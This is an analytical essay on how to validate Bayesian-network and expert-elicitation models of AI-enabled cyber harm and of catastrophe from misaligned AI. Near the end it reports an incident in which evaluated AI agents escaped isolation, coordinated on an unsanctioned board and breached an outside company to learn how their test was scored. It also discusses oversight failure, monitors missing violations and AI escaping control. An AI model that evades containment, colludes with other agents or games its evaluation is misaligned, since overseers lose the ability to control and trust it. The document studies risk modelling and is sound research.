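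The models represent AI capability with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for testing AI systems. SaferAI used Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. For each factor, the researchers chose one benchmark and five of its tasks, from easy to hard. They then asked what value the factor would take if attackers had an AI that could reliably do a given task but nothing harder. The benchmark score is therefore a parent of the factors, and an analyst can enter a score to get an estimate of the damage.

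Murray and colleagues report results for three levels of AI capability. At the baseline, AI gives attackers no significant help. The "state of the art" level represents AI in late 2025 and corresponds to solving 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. At the "saturated" level, AI can do every task in both benchmarks. Murray and colleagues assume that all attackers in a scenario have unrestricted use of the AI and that defences stay the same.

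### One reviewer and three planted errors

SaferAI took its baseline numbers from incident reports, case studies, and government and industry statistics. One specialist then reviewed each baseline model, and the builders usually accepted the specialist's suggested changes. This review tests face validity and some content validity, but it relies on one person's judgment. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer who sees a finished model may anchor on its numbers.

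*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that SaferAI also tested one of its reviewers. The team altered three of the twelve probabilities in a model, rewrote the reasons given for them to match, and warned the reviewer that some values might be false.

| Altered step | Original | Planted | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 85% | A little high; perhaps 60% |
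| Second | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Third | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle to attackers |

The reviewer objected to all three planted values, and Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works as planned. The responses to the first and third steps support this conclusion. The response to the second is ambiguous because a reviewer who finds 90% a little high may have 85% in mind, which is closer to the planted value than to the original.

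The published log covers only the altered steps, so readers can't tell how many of the nine genuine values the reviewer also criticised. The warning probably also made the reviewer more alert than usual. Even a reviewer who notices only 37% of errors would clearly detect three out of three 5% of the time.

Still, the experiment shows why reviewers should check each step. The three original values multiply to 0.315 and the planted ones to 0.191, so the planted errors reduce the attacker's chance of success by only 39%, even though one of them is off by 65 percentage points. A reviewer who saw only the overall chance might have accepted it. A harder version of the experiment would use several reviewers, give them no warning, and delete a step or an arrow as well as change numbers.

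### Nine human experts, one model

SaferAI asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed. The nine followed the IDEA protocol. It can take each expert up to a month of part-time work per model, so SaferAI used it only for ransomware against small companies.

The exercise provides more evidence about reliability than about validity. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues point out that this may partly be because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a quantity has no upper limit. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, perhaps after overlooking it, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability.

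Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. A low correlation suggests that an expert judges their own uncertainty poorly, but only if the group average is roughly right, and the researchers accept that all nine experts might be far from the truth.

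The experts had some calibration training, but the model weights all nine equally. Cooke's method would have weighted them by their answers to seed questions. Seed questions about last year's attack counts or ransom payments would have suited this panel well, because the experts disagreed most about such quantities.

### Language models in place of experts

For the other eight models, SaferAI prompted the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented specialists. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for such panels, describing them as cheap, fast, reproducible enough to audit and able to supply thousands of estimates.

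Murray and colleagues report several tests of the simulated experts.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict from a task's description how long the fastest human team took | The estimates tracked difficulty |
| Raise the difficulty of the tasks that the AI can do | The estimated help to attackers rose |
| Change the attackers' skill or the strength of the defences | The estimates responded coherently |
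| Base the estimate on Cybench, then on BountyBench, for the same AI | The two estimates were within 3.6 percentage points |
| Compare the estimates with those of two groups of human experts | They closely matched one group |

The second and third tests are directional, so estimates ten times too low could pass both. An estimator that barely moved from the baseline regardless of the benchmark score would easily pass the consistency test, because its answers for both benchmarks would be nearly identical. In the last test, matching one of two human groups is weak support unless there is a reason to trust that group more than the other.

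The results for the full ransomware model were also less orderly than the second test suggests. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts sometimes expected less harm from an AI that could do harder tasks, although they were told in the prompt that it could do all the easier ones too. The total risk based on the human experts' estimates rose steadily as the tasks got harder. The researchers suggest that the language model may have responded to how relevant each task seemed, or that their ranking of the tasks may have been wrong.

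The ransomware model is the only one with both human and simulated estimates. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound because the model multiplies its factors. If three quantities were each 70% too low, the damage figure would be too low by a factor of 37. In practice, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times that of the simulated experts.

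This leaves open which group was right, but it means the close match on probabilities gives little reassurance about the eight models without human estimates. The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the humans did, perhaps because all five were roles played by one language model and so were not independent sources. One human specialist reviewed all the simulated estimates for implausible values.

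### Which kinds of validity did SaferAI test?

Most of Murray and colleagues' checks can be matched to one of Pitchforth and Mengersen's seven types of validity, although the checks are not organised by type.

| Type of validity | Check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nomological | Scenarios built from established classifications of attackers, targets and attack steps | New kinds of attack |
| Face | One reviewer for each baseline and one for the simulated estimates | Several independent reviewers |
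| Content | Four specialists helped to choose and refine the scenarios | Defenders' responses and unmodelled routes to success |
| Concurrent | Human and simulated estimates compared in one model | Comparison with another network or with insurance claims |
| Convergent | None reported | Comparison with models of similar crimes |
| Discriminant | None reported | Comparison with models of different risks |
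| Predictive | Directional tests of the simulated experts | Comparison with real attacks and losses |

The entry for concurrent validity is more favorable than the evidence supports. The human and simulated experts filled in the same network, so comparing their answers could not reveal a missing arrow or factor. Comparing the network with one that a separate team had structured itself would be a much better test.

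### Missing routes, linked factors and extreme losses

SaferAI set every leak probability to zero, so an attack can succeed only by a route in the model. Murray and colleagues say they did this for simplicity and do not claim to have included every route. As in the outage network, this can distort the estimated uplift as well as the total risk, and here the model can overstate or understate the uplift. Suppose the modelled route succeeds 5% of the time and other routes would succeed 2% of the time, so the true chance of success is 6.9%. If AI doubles only the modelled route's chance of success, the true chance rises by 71%, but the model gives 100%. If AI also triples the chance of success by the other routes, the true chance rises to 15.4%, which is more than double, so the model's figure is too low.

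The models also simplify how the steps of an attack depend on one another. Suppose half of all attackers succeed at any step 90% of the time, and the other half 10% of the time. Their average chance of completing ten steps is 17%, but multiplying the average for each step, 50%, gives only 0.1%. SaferAI avoids most of this error by asking experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one. In this example, that chance is 50% for the first step and 82% for each of the other nine, which gives 8.4% overall. This is about half the true figure, because nine successes are stronger evidence of skill than one. Experts would get the right answer if they took success at the previous step to imply success at all the earlier ones. Limiting each scenario to one class of attacker also reduces the problem.

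The four main factors have a similar problem. More people may attempt an attack if it is more likely to succeed, but the models do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success. Suppose a new AI tool is equally likely to triple all four factors or change none of them. Damage is then either 81 times the baseline or unchanged, so expected damage is 41 times the baseline. If the factors vary independently, each still averages twice its baseline, but expected damage is only 16 times the baseline. SaferAI's simulation preserves part of the link by drawing all the factors from one expert at a time, so an expert who expects large effects on every factor produces large totals.

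The method is also weak on extreme losses, because the experts gave ranges for average damage, not for the damage from the worst attacks. If 99 attacks in 100 cost $100,000 and one costs $50 million, the average is $599,000. An expert who has seen only typical attacks could easily estimate the average at close to $100,000. Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate risk where rare attacks cause much of the damage, and recommend modelling those attacks separately.

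Other simplifications probably raise the estimates, since in reality some attackers won't use AI, safeguards will stop others, and defenders will adopt AI too. Because there are errors in both directions, the structure alone doesn't show whether the totals are too high or too low.

### When AI appears to reduce risk

In two of the nine models, those for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, total risk is lower with AI at the late-2025 level than without AI. In the espionage model, all four factors fall, including the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes.

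Murray and colleagues give two explanations. One is that the simulated experts expected AI tools to slow attackers down or mislead them. That may happen to some attackers at first, but a skilled state group could stop using a tool that hindered it. The other is a fault in the estimates. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which alone can lower the average.

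For quantities, the models calculate the average as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 20 but could be anything from 10 to 120. The average is (10 + 4 × 20 + 120) / 6 = 35. A simulated expert then estimates that AI will raise the most likely number to 22, with a range of 15 to 30. The new average is (15 + 4 × 22 + 30) / 6, or about 22, so the average in the model falls by 37% even though the expert predicted a 10% increase.

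A reviewer who looked only at the most likely values would miss this fault, but a directional test on the averages would have exposed it. The fault also appears outside the two scenarios with lower totals. Murray and colleagues found the same effect on individual factors in models of data theft, the sale of stolen access and attacks that overload websites. In those models, increases in other factors outweighed it.

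Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the results can still help with relative and directional questions, such as which risks to address first, but this is harder to accept for the eight models with simulated experts. If a baseline range is lopsided and the new range isn't, the model can get the direction of an effect wrong, and a comparison between two scenarios may reflect the shapes of their baseline ranges more than the effects of AI.

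### Could real losses prove the models wrong?

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say it would count against a model if it predicted a tenfold rise in damage over the baseline and consistent yearly records showed no effect. The model's estimates and choice of variables should then be reviewed. They also predict that once AI can complete every BountyBench task, the number of ransomware attacks per group, a variable in one of their models, should rise enough for companies that monitor attacks to notice.

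AI has become more capable since SaferAI set its late-2025 level. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practising attacks. A version of the model Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. But an analyst can't enter these results in SaferAI's Bayesian networks, which accept only scores on Cybench and BountyBench. The networks also can't distinguish an AI that barely completes the hardest benchmark task from one that is far more capable.

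The records of harm are no easier to use. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects several figures for phishing. An industry group counted about 275,000 attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the second quarter of 2025. The increase began before generative AI was widely available, and the counts don't measure damage. The FBI received 193,407 complaints of phishing and related impersonation in 2024, with reported losses of just over $70 million, but many victims never file a complaint. Neither count separates attackers by skill, although SaferAI's scenarios do.

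These figures end too early and cover too broad a category to test the models' predictions for the AI of 2026. When SaferAI presented the work in 2026, it said that a comparison with real incidents still had to be done. A fair comparison would need benchmark scores for the AI that attackers use, and losses from one scenario measured the same way before and after.

Even then, losses could rise less than tenfold without the estimate being wrong. Suppose AI multiplies the damage an attacker causes by ten, but only 20% of attackers use it. Total damage rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 times the baseline. If better defences then halve the losses, the total is only 1.4 times the baseline, which could be mistaken for an ordinary bad year. SaferAI could attribute almost any shortfall to slow adoption or better defences, so it would also have to predict both before looking at the losses.

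Murray and colleagues propose a cleaner test: registering predictions before controlled studies that compare people's performance with and without AI. Such a study could test the estimated chance of success at one step of an attack, but not the estimates of how many criminals will attempt one or how much damage they will cause. The human and simulated experts disagreed most on those two quantities.

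### The Berkeley phishing network

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity want to use Bayesian networks to decide when an AI system's cyber risk becomes intolerable. AI companies usually define this threshold by what a system can do, using phrases such as "meaningful uplift" that are hard to measure. A network could combine test results, attack records and expert opinion into a probability that a system has crossed the threshold.

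The paper's example is a small phishing network. Its nodes include how well AI writes and how well email filters work, and its outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. The paper presents the network as an illustration and leaves validation to future research, for which it recommends Pitchforth and Mengersen's framework. It adapts five of the framework's seven types of validity and gives no examples for the other two, convergent and discriminant validity.

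One proposed test of predictive validity is whether a network, given earlier data, would have predicted two AI-assisted hacking campaigns from 2025. This is a good idea in principle, but both campaigns feature prominently in the introduction of the report that proposes the test, so anyone who builds the network after reading it will already know about them. Less famous incidents would make a better test.

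The evidence Jackson and colleagues collect shows that the network's estimate will depend heavily on its structure. In one experiment, 54% of recipients clicked a link in emails from an automated AI system, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. Human experts did about as well as the AI. AI therefore multiplies the click rate by 4.5 for a criminal who would otherwise send ordinary emails, but barely changes it for one who could hire an expert, so the network needs a node for the type of attacker.

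The network also needs a node for defences. In the same study, an AI detector caught 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. If the emails it missed were as persuasive as the rest, only about 1.5% of the AI's emails would get past the detector and be clicked, compared with 12% of ordinary emails without the detector. A network that left out defensive AI could get the direction of the overall change wrong.

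Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are often unavailable, that experts disagree about how serious the threats are, and that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products. They add that a network's structure, as well as its numbers, would need regular revision. Most importantly for validation, there is no standard method for turning a test result into a probability. SaferAI asked experts to estimate the probabilities, and its results show how much the estimates depend on which experts are asked.

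### Is it better to ask for the total?

Some AI safety researchers doubt that SaferAI should divide the problem into so many parts. They would instead describe an AI system in detail to cybersecurity experts and ask directly how much damage it will cause. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* takes this approach to biological risk, with 46 subject experts and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached several specified capabilities.

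The main argument for asking experts directly is that they can account for factors the model leaves out. If attacks become very profitable, more criminals will attempt them. If losses grow, companies will spend more on defence and governments may intervene. Attackers may also run out of easy targets. Any of these could change the total more than an error in one step would, and SaferAI's models include none of them. Experts can also learn more about an AI system from a detailed description than from two benchmark scores.

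SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier. Experts asked about total damage may each imagine a different scenario, and then nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or about the question. Separate factors also show where the risk comes from, which defenders need to know and a single total can't show. The researchers cite older studies discussed in the textbook *Uncertain Judgements*, including a 1996 study by Kleinmuntz and colleagues, which found that people gave better estimates when they answered questions about the parts. They accept that the findings may not apply to models like theirs.

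SaferAI also cites as an advantage that experts agree more readily on narrow questions. The critics reply, persuasively, that if experts agree about every part but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together. That disagreement doesn't appear in the model because its builders chose the structure themselves. SaferAI's researchers respond that the experts may have had different scenarios in mind when they gave their totals. Both explanations are possible, and interviewing the experts about their totals would help distinguish them.

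Whether decomposition is more accurate than a direct estimate depends partly on how errors combine. Suppose experts typically misjudge each of ten inputs by a factor of 1.5, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Many of the errors cancel, and the total is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.6. That is more accurate than a direct estimate that is typically wrong by a factor of five, but less accurate than one that is typically wrong by a factor of two. If all ten errors go the same way, the total is wrong by a factor of 58. Shared errors are a serious possibility here because the same experts estimate every input from the same benchmarks.

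SaferAI would like to estimate harm both directly and from its component factors, using the direct estimates to check the detailed ones. A large gap between them would show that something was missing from the model or from the experts' reasoning, but outcome data would be needed to tell which estimate was more accurate. Researchers could randomly split a panel of experts, give both halves the same information, and ask one half to estimate next year's total losses and the other half to estimate the factors. They could then score both forecasts against the recorded losses.

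A single scenario would prove little, because either method could do better by luck. If the two were equally good, decomposition would do better in at least 15 of 20 independent comparisons only about 2% of the time, so that result would be convincing. The experiment would work for phishing and ransomware, which cause measurable losses every year, but not for an attack that shuts down much of a country's infrastructure.

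## What changes when the outcome is a catastrophe that has never happened?

Phishing and ransomware cause losses every year, so comparing forecasts with recorded losses should eventually reveal the bad ones. No AI system has ever wiped out humanity or permanently taken power from it, so forecasts of such a catastrophe can't be checked this way. Researchers have still built models that estimate its probability. Most of these models concern misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

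### Models of AI catastrophe

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* divides the path to catastrophe into six steps. Roughly, people build transformative AI, the AI pursues objectives in the world, it has reasons to seek power, it is capable enough to threaten humanity, it stays misaligned despite safety work, and the result is catastrophic. Carlsmith estimates the probability of each step given the earlier ones, then multiplies these to get about a 5% probability of catastrophe.

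Copying even a short chain of probabilities can introduce errors. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, which explains how to turn such arguments into Bayesian networks, lists the six probabilities as 0.80, 0.95, 0.40, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.65 and gives their product as 5%. They actually multiply to 6.4%, so they probably don't reproduce Carlsmith's figures exactly. Checking the multiplication is enough to find this verification failure.

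The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) put Carlsmith's argument into modelling software as an "inside view", based on reasoning about how a catastrophe would come about. It combined this with an "outside view" based on more general prior beliefs. The result was a software demonstration, not a tested forecast. Laying out the arguments helps reviewers check content validity because they can see what is missing. However, the weight given to each view is another judgment that nobody can check against outcomes.

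A Bayesian network from 2022 estimates the chance that a misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes an existential catastrophe. Its builder, a specialist in modelling complex inference rather than AI, objected that a single chain of steps hides causes that several steps share. The network has more structure than a chain, with eleven nodes, five of which have no parents.

| Node without parents | Probability in 2070 |
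|---|---|
| Building an AGI is affordable and technically feasible | 65% |
| A workable design exists | 65% |
| Developers cannot recognise the AGI's dangerous features | 50% |
| Developers do not understand the system they put it into | 40% |
| That system gives the AGI the means to cause a catastrophe | 20% |

If a workable design exists, the AGI has a misaligned goal with probability 0.8 when developers don't understand the surrounding system and 0.6 when they do. It escapes human control with the same probabilities. Developers lack that understanding with probability 0.4, so the chance of both a misaligned goal and an escape is 0.4 × 0.8² + 0.6 × 0.6², or 0.47.

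The network then assigns an 80% chance that someone would want to build and use such an AGI if its dangers are hidden, and a 1% chance if they are visible, which averages to about 40%. With that incentive, people almost certainly build it and a catastrophe almost certainly follows. Without it, both are much less likely. Multiplying the probabilities gives about a 1.6% chance of a catastrophe by 2070. The builder also ran the network 10,000 times for each year with randomly varied inputs, and reports 1.68% by 2070, with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points, and 6.5% by 2100.

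The result depends heavily on a few guesses. The total risk is proportional to the 20% chance that the surrounding system gives the AGI the means, so raising that chance to 50% raises the total to 3.9%. The builder recommends more research on this number. Whether developers can see the danger matters even more, because the risk is 2.9% if they can't and 0.23% if they can. That difference depends on the assumption that almost nobody would want an AGI they knew to be dangerous and uncontrollable, which competition between companies or countries could easily make false.

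The builder reports no expert review and no test of the network's behaviour against expectations written down beforehand. The tables use colour to separate probabilities that follow from logic, those adapted from earlier analyses, and new placeholders, which helps readers see how well each number is supported. The builder also notes that another analysis reached a very similar total, but the agreement adds little support because that analysis also appears to have started from Carlsmith's argument.

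### What is lost compared with cyber harm

SaferAI's cyber models can start from a baseline because criminals attacked companies before they had AI, but an AI catastrophe has no base rate. Its last steps also have no close equivalent. Nuclear engineers could study valve failures, small leaks and eventually a partly melted core, but no AI system has taken control of even a small country's government. An analyst can count cases of AI agents breaking rules, but must rely entirely on argument to estimate the probability that such behaviour ends in catastrophe.

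Evidence also goes out of date quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2% around the start of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. A study of how often AI systems evade oversight may take a year to design, run and publish. By then, developers have replaced the systems it tested, and the newer ones may behave better or worse.

The routes to catastrophe that a network omits may matter more than those it includes. In the misalignment network, 30 of the final table's 32 rows set the probability of catastrophe to zero, because a catastrophe is possible only if an AGI exists, has a misaligned goal, escapes control and has enough power. The network therefore leaves out a gradual loss of human control to many AI systems, none of which could cause a catastrophe alone. If omitted routes like this had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2070, the total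 probability would rise from 1.6% to about 2.6%. Human misuse of AI is outside the network's scope, so a government estimating the total risk from AI would need another model for misuse.

Survival so far is very weak evidence that the risk is low, because a few years without a catastrophe would be likely whether the yearly risk were tiny or a hundred times higher, and those years involved weaker AI than the forecast is about. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, anyone who checks the record will also find that it hasn't happened, however high the risk was. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence from survival, but the disagreement matters little here because that evidence is already so weak.

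### The 272 experts

With so little data, the probabilities have to come from experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method to survey 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks in their own areas of expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years.

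If governments and companies take no additional measures, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm is at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It is highest for AI with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0% and centralisation of power at 18.0%. With "pragmatic" measures, the first two estimates fall to 12%.

The 95% interval around the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how precisely the survey estimated the average. It doesn't directly measure how much the experts disagreed. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, so the standard deviation of their individual answers must have been roughly 14 to 31 percentage points to produce an interval that wide. Saeri and colleagues confirm that the experts diverged sharply on how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. One expert put the chance of catastrophe from governance failures at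 40%, while the panel's average was about 14%.

"Catastrophic" also covers very different events, including more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, and intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported odds of one in five that AI would acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do enough harm to kill millions of people. An expert who expected a $150 billion cyberattack and no deaths would have contributed to the same figure. A network builder who copied 21.5% into a node labelled "millions die" would be making the mistake of changing a state's definition while keeping its probability.

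A reader also cannot combine the 18 risks without a model of how they depend on one another. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they all arose from the same event, the chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the joint probability, and they warn that catastrophes are likely to be correlated. A Bayesian network could represent these correlations, but someone would have to specify the arrows between the risks and their causes.

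Other groups give much lower figures. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that estimated a 0.01% to 0.35% chance by 2030, though for a far worse event, on the order of 800 million deaths. Different definitions don't explain all such gaps. In one exercise with 22 participants, two groups' estimates for the same event, an existential catastrophe by 2100, differed by a factor of more than 160. Domain experts who were worried about AI put the chance at 20%, while a sceptical group, mostly "superforecasters" with strong records on other questions, put it at 0.12%.

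The 272 experts may lean towards high estimates. They were specialists in AI risk, some had volunteered, and most had no record as forecasters. But generalists may not know enough to distinguish between 24 technical risks. The survey usefully establishes what a large group of specialists believed in late 2025, but it can't show whether specialists or generalists are right.

### How good are forecasts about AI?

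People's accuracy on near-term questions might show whose forecasts of a catastrophe to trust. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that were resolved first.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and experts gave 24.6%. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both expected too much progress in green technology. Individual forecasters did no better than they would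 have by assuming nothing would change. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, and always forecasting "no" works well on those.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risk. The most accurate quarter were not consistently more or less worried than the rest, so picking the better forecasters can't settle the dispute between 20% and 0.12%. This may change when more questions resolve in 2030. But there is good reason to expect a weak link, because a person can predict benchmark scores well without special insight into whether an AI system would seize power.

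More recent forecasts of AI progress have also mostly been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public missed by the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 was higher than most, but AI reached 94% in September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof.

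Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found, however, that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, including 40% for FrontierMath when the result was 40.7%. The large miss was on Cybench, the set of security puzzles that SaferAI uses, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. People have therefore been better at predicting how soon AI would change the economy than at predicting what it can do, and a catastrophe depends on more than AI's capabilities.

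In the misalignment network, this record bears mainly on the two nodes for feasibility and design, whose probabilities look too low. The network gives a 5.6% chance that someone will have built an AGI by 2043. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert on its panel of AI experts gives a 23% chance that by 2030 AI will outcompete any human software engineer and do years of research in days or weeks. Such an AI would probably meet the network's definition of AGI.

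But correcting these nodes can change the answer only by a limited amount. If both were certain by 2070 and nothing else changed, the total would rise from 1.6% to 3.7%. Benchmark scores don't measure whether the AGI would have a misaligned goal, whether it could escape control, or whether its surroundings would give it the means to cause a catastrophe, so a forecaster with a perfect record on capability could still be wrong about all three.

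### Which parts can be tested now?

Some of the steps between capability and catastrophe leave evidence. A builder could add nodes for them and publish predictions before the results are known. The examples below are suggestions, and each would need a date and a numerical threshold.

| Node | Possible prediction | What the result would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI completes a fixed set of month-long research projects | Whether it would use the ability harmfully |
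| Agents acting outside their instructions | Confirmed violations per million tasks | Whether agents would do the same when far more is at stake |
| Failure of oversight | Share of deliberately planted violations that monitors miss | Whether monitors would catch an AI that was trying to fool them |
| Speed of response | Hours from the first violation until people stop the agent | Whether they could stop one that resisted |

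The second prediction uses a rate because a count alone would mislead. If agents break their instructions 10 times in a million tasks one year and 30 times in ten million the next, incidents have tripled but the rate has fallen by 70%. Developers know how many tasks their agents perform, but outsiders usually don't, so this test would require companies to publish task totals as well as incidents.

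Builders can also ask experts which future events would change their minds. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* describes a 2024 study by McCaslin and colleagues in which experts arranged such events into conditional trees, a simplified form of Bayesian network. The experts gave a 17% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. That rose to 31.6% if AI caused an "administrative disempowerment" by 2030, and fell to 14.3% if it didn't.

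The experts gave a 37% chance of that event. These figures are inconsistent, because 0.37 × 31.6% + 0.63 × 14.3% is 20.7%, not 17%. Combining different experts' answers can cause such a mismatch even if each expert is consistent, but it still needs to be resolved before anyone enters the numbers in a network. In 2030, analysts will be able to judge from the record whether the 37% was reasonable, but they won't be able to test the 31.6%, which is an opinion about what would follow.

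### Scoring a prediction of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, as Axios reported, an OpenAI model broke containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored.

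Suppose two groups had published networks on 1 January 2026. Each network gave a probability that, before the end of the year, an AI agent under evaluation would enter an outside organisation's computers without permission, and that the developer or an independent investigator would confirm it. The first network put the probability at 30% and the second at 3%. The breach would count under that wording, and it would favour the first network by 10 to 1. On the logarithmic score, where lower is better, the first would get 1.2 and the second 3.5. Someone who had thought the two equally credible would now give the first a 91% chance of being the better one on this node.

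The result would apply to only part of the network. If both groups had put the chance that such a breach leads to a catastrophe at one in a million, the breach would provide no evidence about that number. It also would not clearly support a node for "AI seeks power", because wanting to know how a test is scored is a different motive. The groups would need to have said beforehand whether such a case counted as seeking power. Scoring the escape from isolation and the attack as two independent successes would also be wrong, since the attack depended on the escape.

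Now suppose the second group had published nothing in January. After reading about the breach, it builds a network that gives such an event a 90% chance in 2026. This network fits the incident better than either of the earlier ones, but it could not have failed, because its builders chose the number to fit. They may also have chosen which event to model. If there are twenty kinds of striking incident and each has an independent 5% chance of happening in a year, at least one will happen in 64% of years. Someone who waits to see which one occurs can usually present a model that appears to have predicted it.

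It is reasonable to revise a network using the breach. The revised network then needs to be tested on a new prediction, such as the number of similar breaches in the following year.

### Should these probabilities inform policy?

One side holds that such probability estimates are too unreliable. Policy analysts use "deep uncertainty" for situations in which nobody can confidently list the possible futures, let alone give them probabilities. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* places the governance of AI in this category. On this view, a figure such as 1.68% is more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies, and a minister who sees it may forget the guesses behind it. Analysts can instead look for measures that work acceptably in many futures and that governments can reverse.

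Defenders reply that the guesses exist whether or not anyone writes them down. Someone who calls an AI catastrophe "unlikely" has also made assumptions about feasibility, misalignment and control, but readers can't see them. In the misalignment network, a critic can find the 1% probability that people would want a visibly dangerous AGI, and object to it. Defenders also regard probabilities as statements of reasonable belief, which can apply to an event that happens once or never.

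Their other argument is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $1 trillion loss. Judged by expected losses alone, it is worth buying if the chance without it is above 0.2%. A government that refuses it on grounds of cost is acting as if the chance were lower, even if its officials say the probability is unknowable.

The example also shows when unreliable estimates are good enough to act on. If credible estimates run from 0.3% to 20%, they all support the $1 billion measure, so the government doesn't need to know which is right. If the measure costs $50 billion, the chance has to exceed 10%, and the estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Using the estimates this way is defensible because the decision depends on the whole range. But the range may be too narrow, especially if all the estimates come from models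 that omit the same routes to catastrophe.

Comparing a single estimate with a fixed limit is harder to defend. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the 272-expert survey, points out that most established frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is a strong argument for action if the 10% is roughly right. But Saeri and colleagues write that their averages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions of harm could move a risk across the 10% line. A regulator could reasonably use the survey to decide which risks to investigate first, but would need better evidence before treating 9% and 11% differently.

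### Stating what the network leaves out

Both sides could accept a number more easily if the analyst also stated what it doesn't cover. In *This Is What We Don't Know*, Sahlin, Helle and Perepolkin (2021) recommend reporting two kinds of uncertainty when Bayesian networks are used to assess environmental risks: direct uncertainty about a prediction, which an analyst can express as a probability or a range, and indirect uncertainty, which concerns the strength of the knowledge behind the assessment.

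The misalignment network's standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points measures direct uncertainty, which is how much the output varies when the inputs vary and the structure stays fixed. Running the network ten million times instead of 10,000 would make that figure more exact, but it still wouldn't account for a missing arrow or an unlisted route. The colour-coded tables give some information about indirect uncertainty, but a reader who sees only "1.68%, plus or minus 1.25" won't know that some of the most influential inputs are placeholders.

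A fuller report would give the 1.6% as the risk from the listed routes, and list the routes left out and the inputs that have no evidence behind them. It could also include a rough allowance for a wrong structure. Suppose the builder thinks the structure has a 20% chance of being badly wrong, in which case the risk could be anything from 0% to 10%. The overall risk is then between 0.8 × 1.6% and 0.8 × 1.6% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 1.3% to 3.3%.

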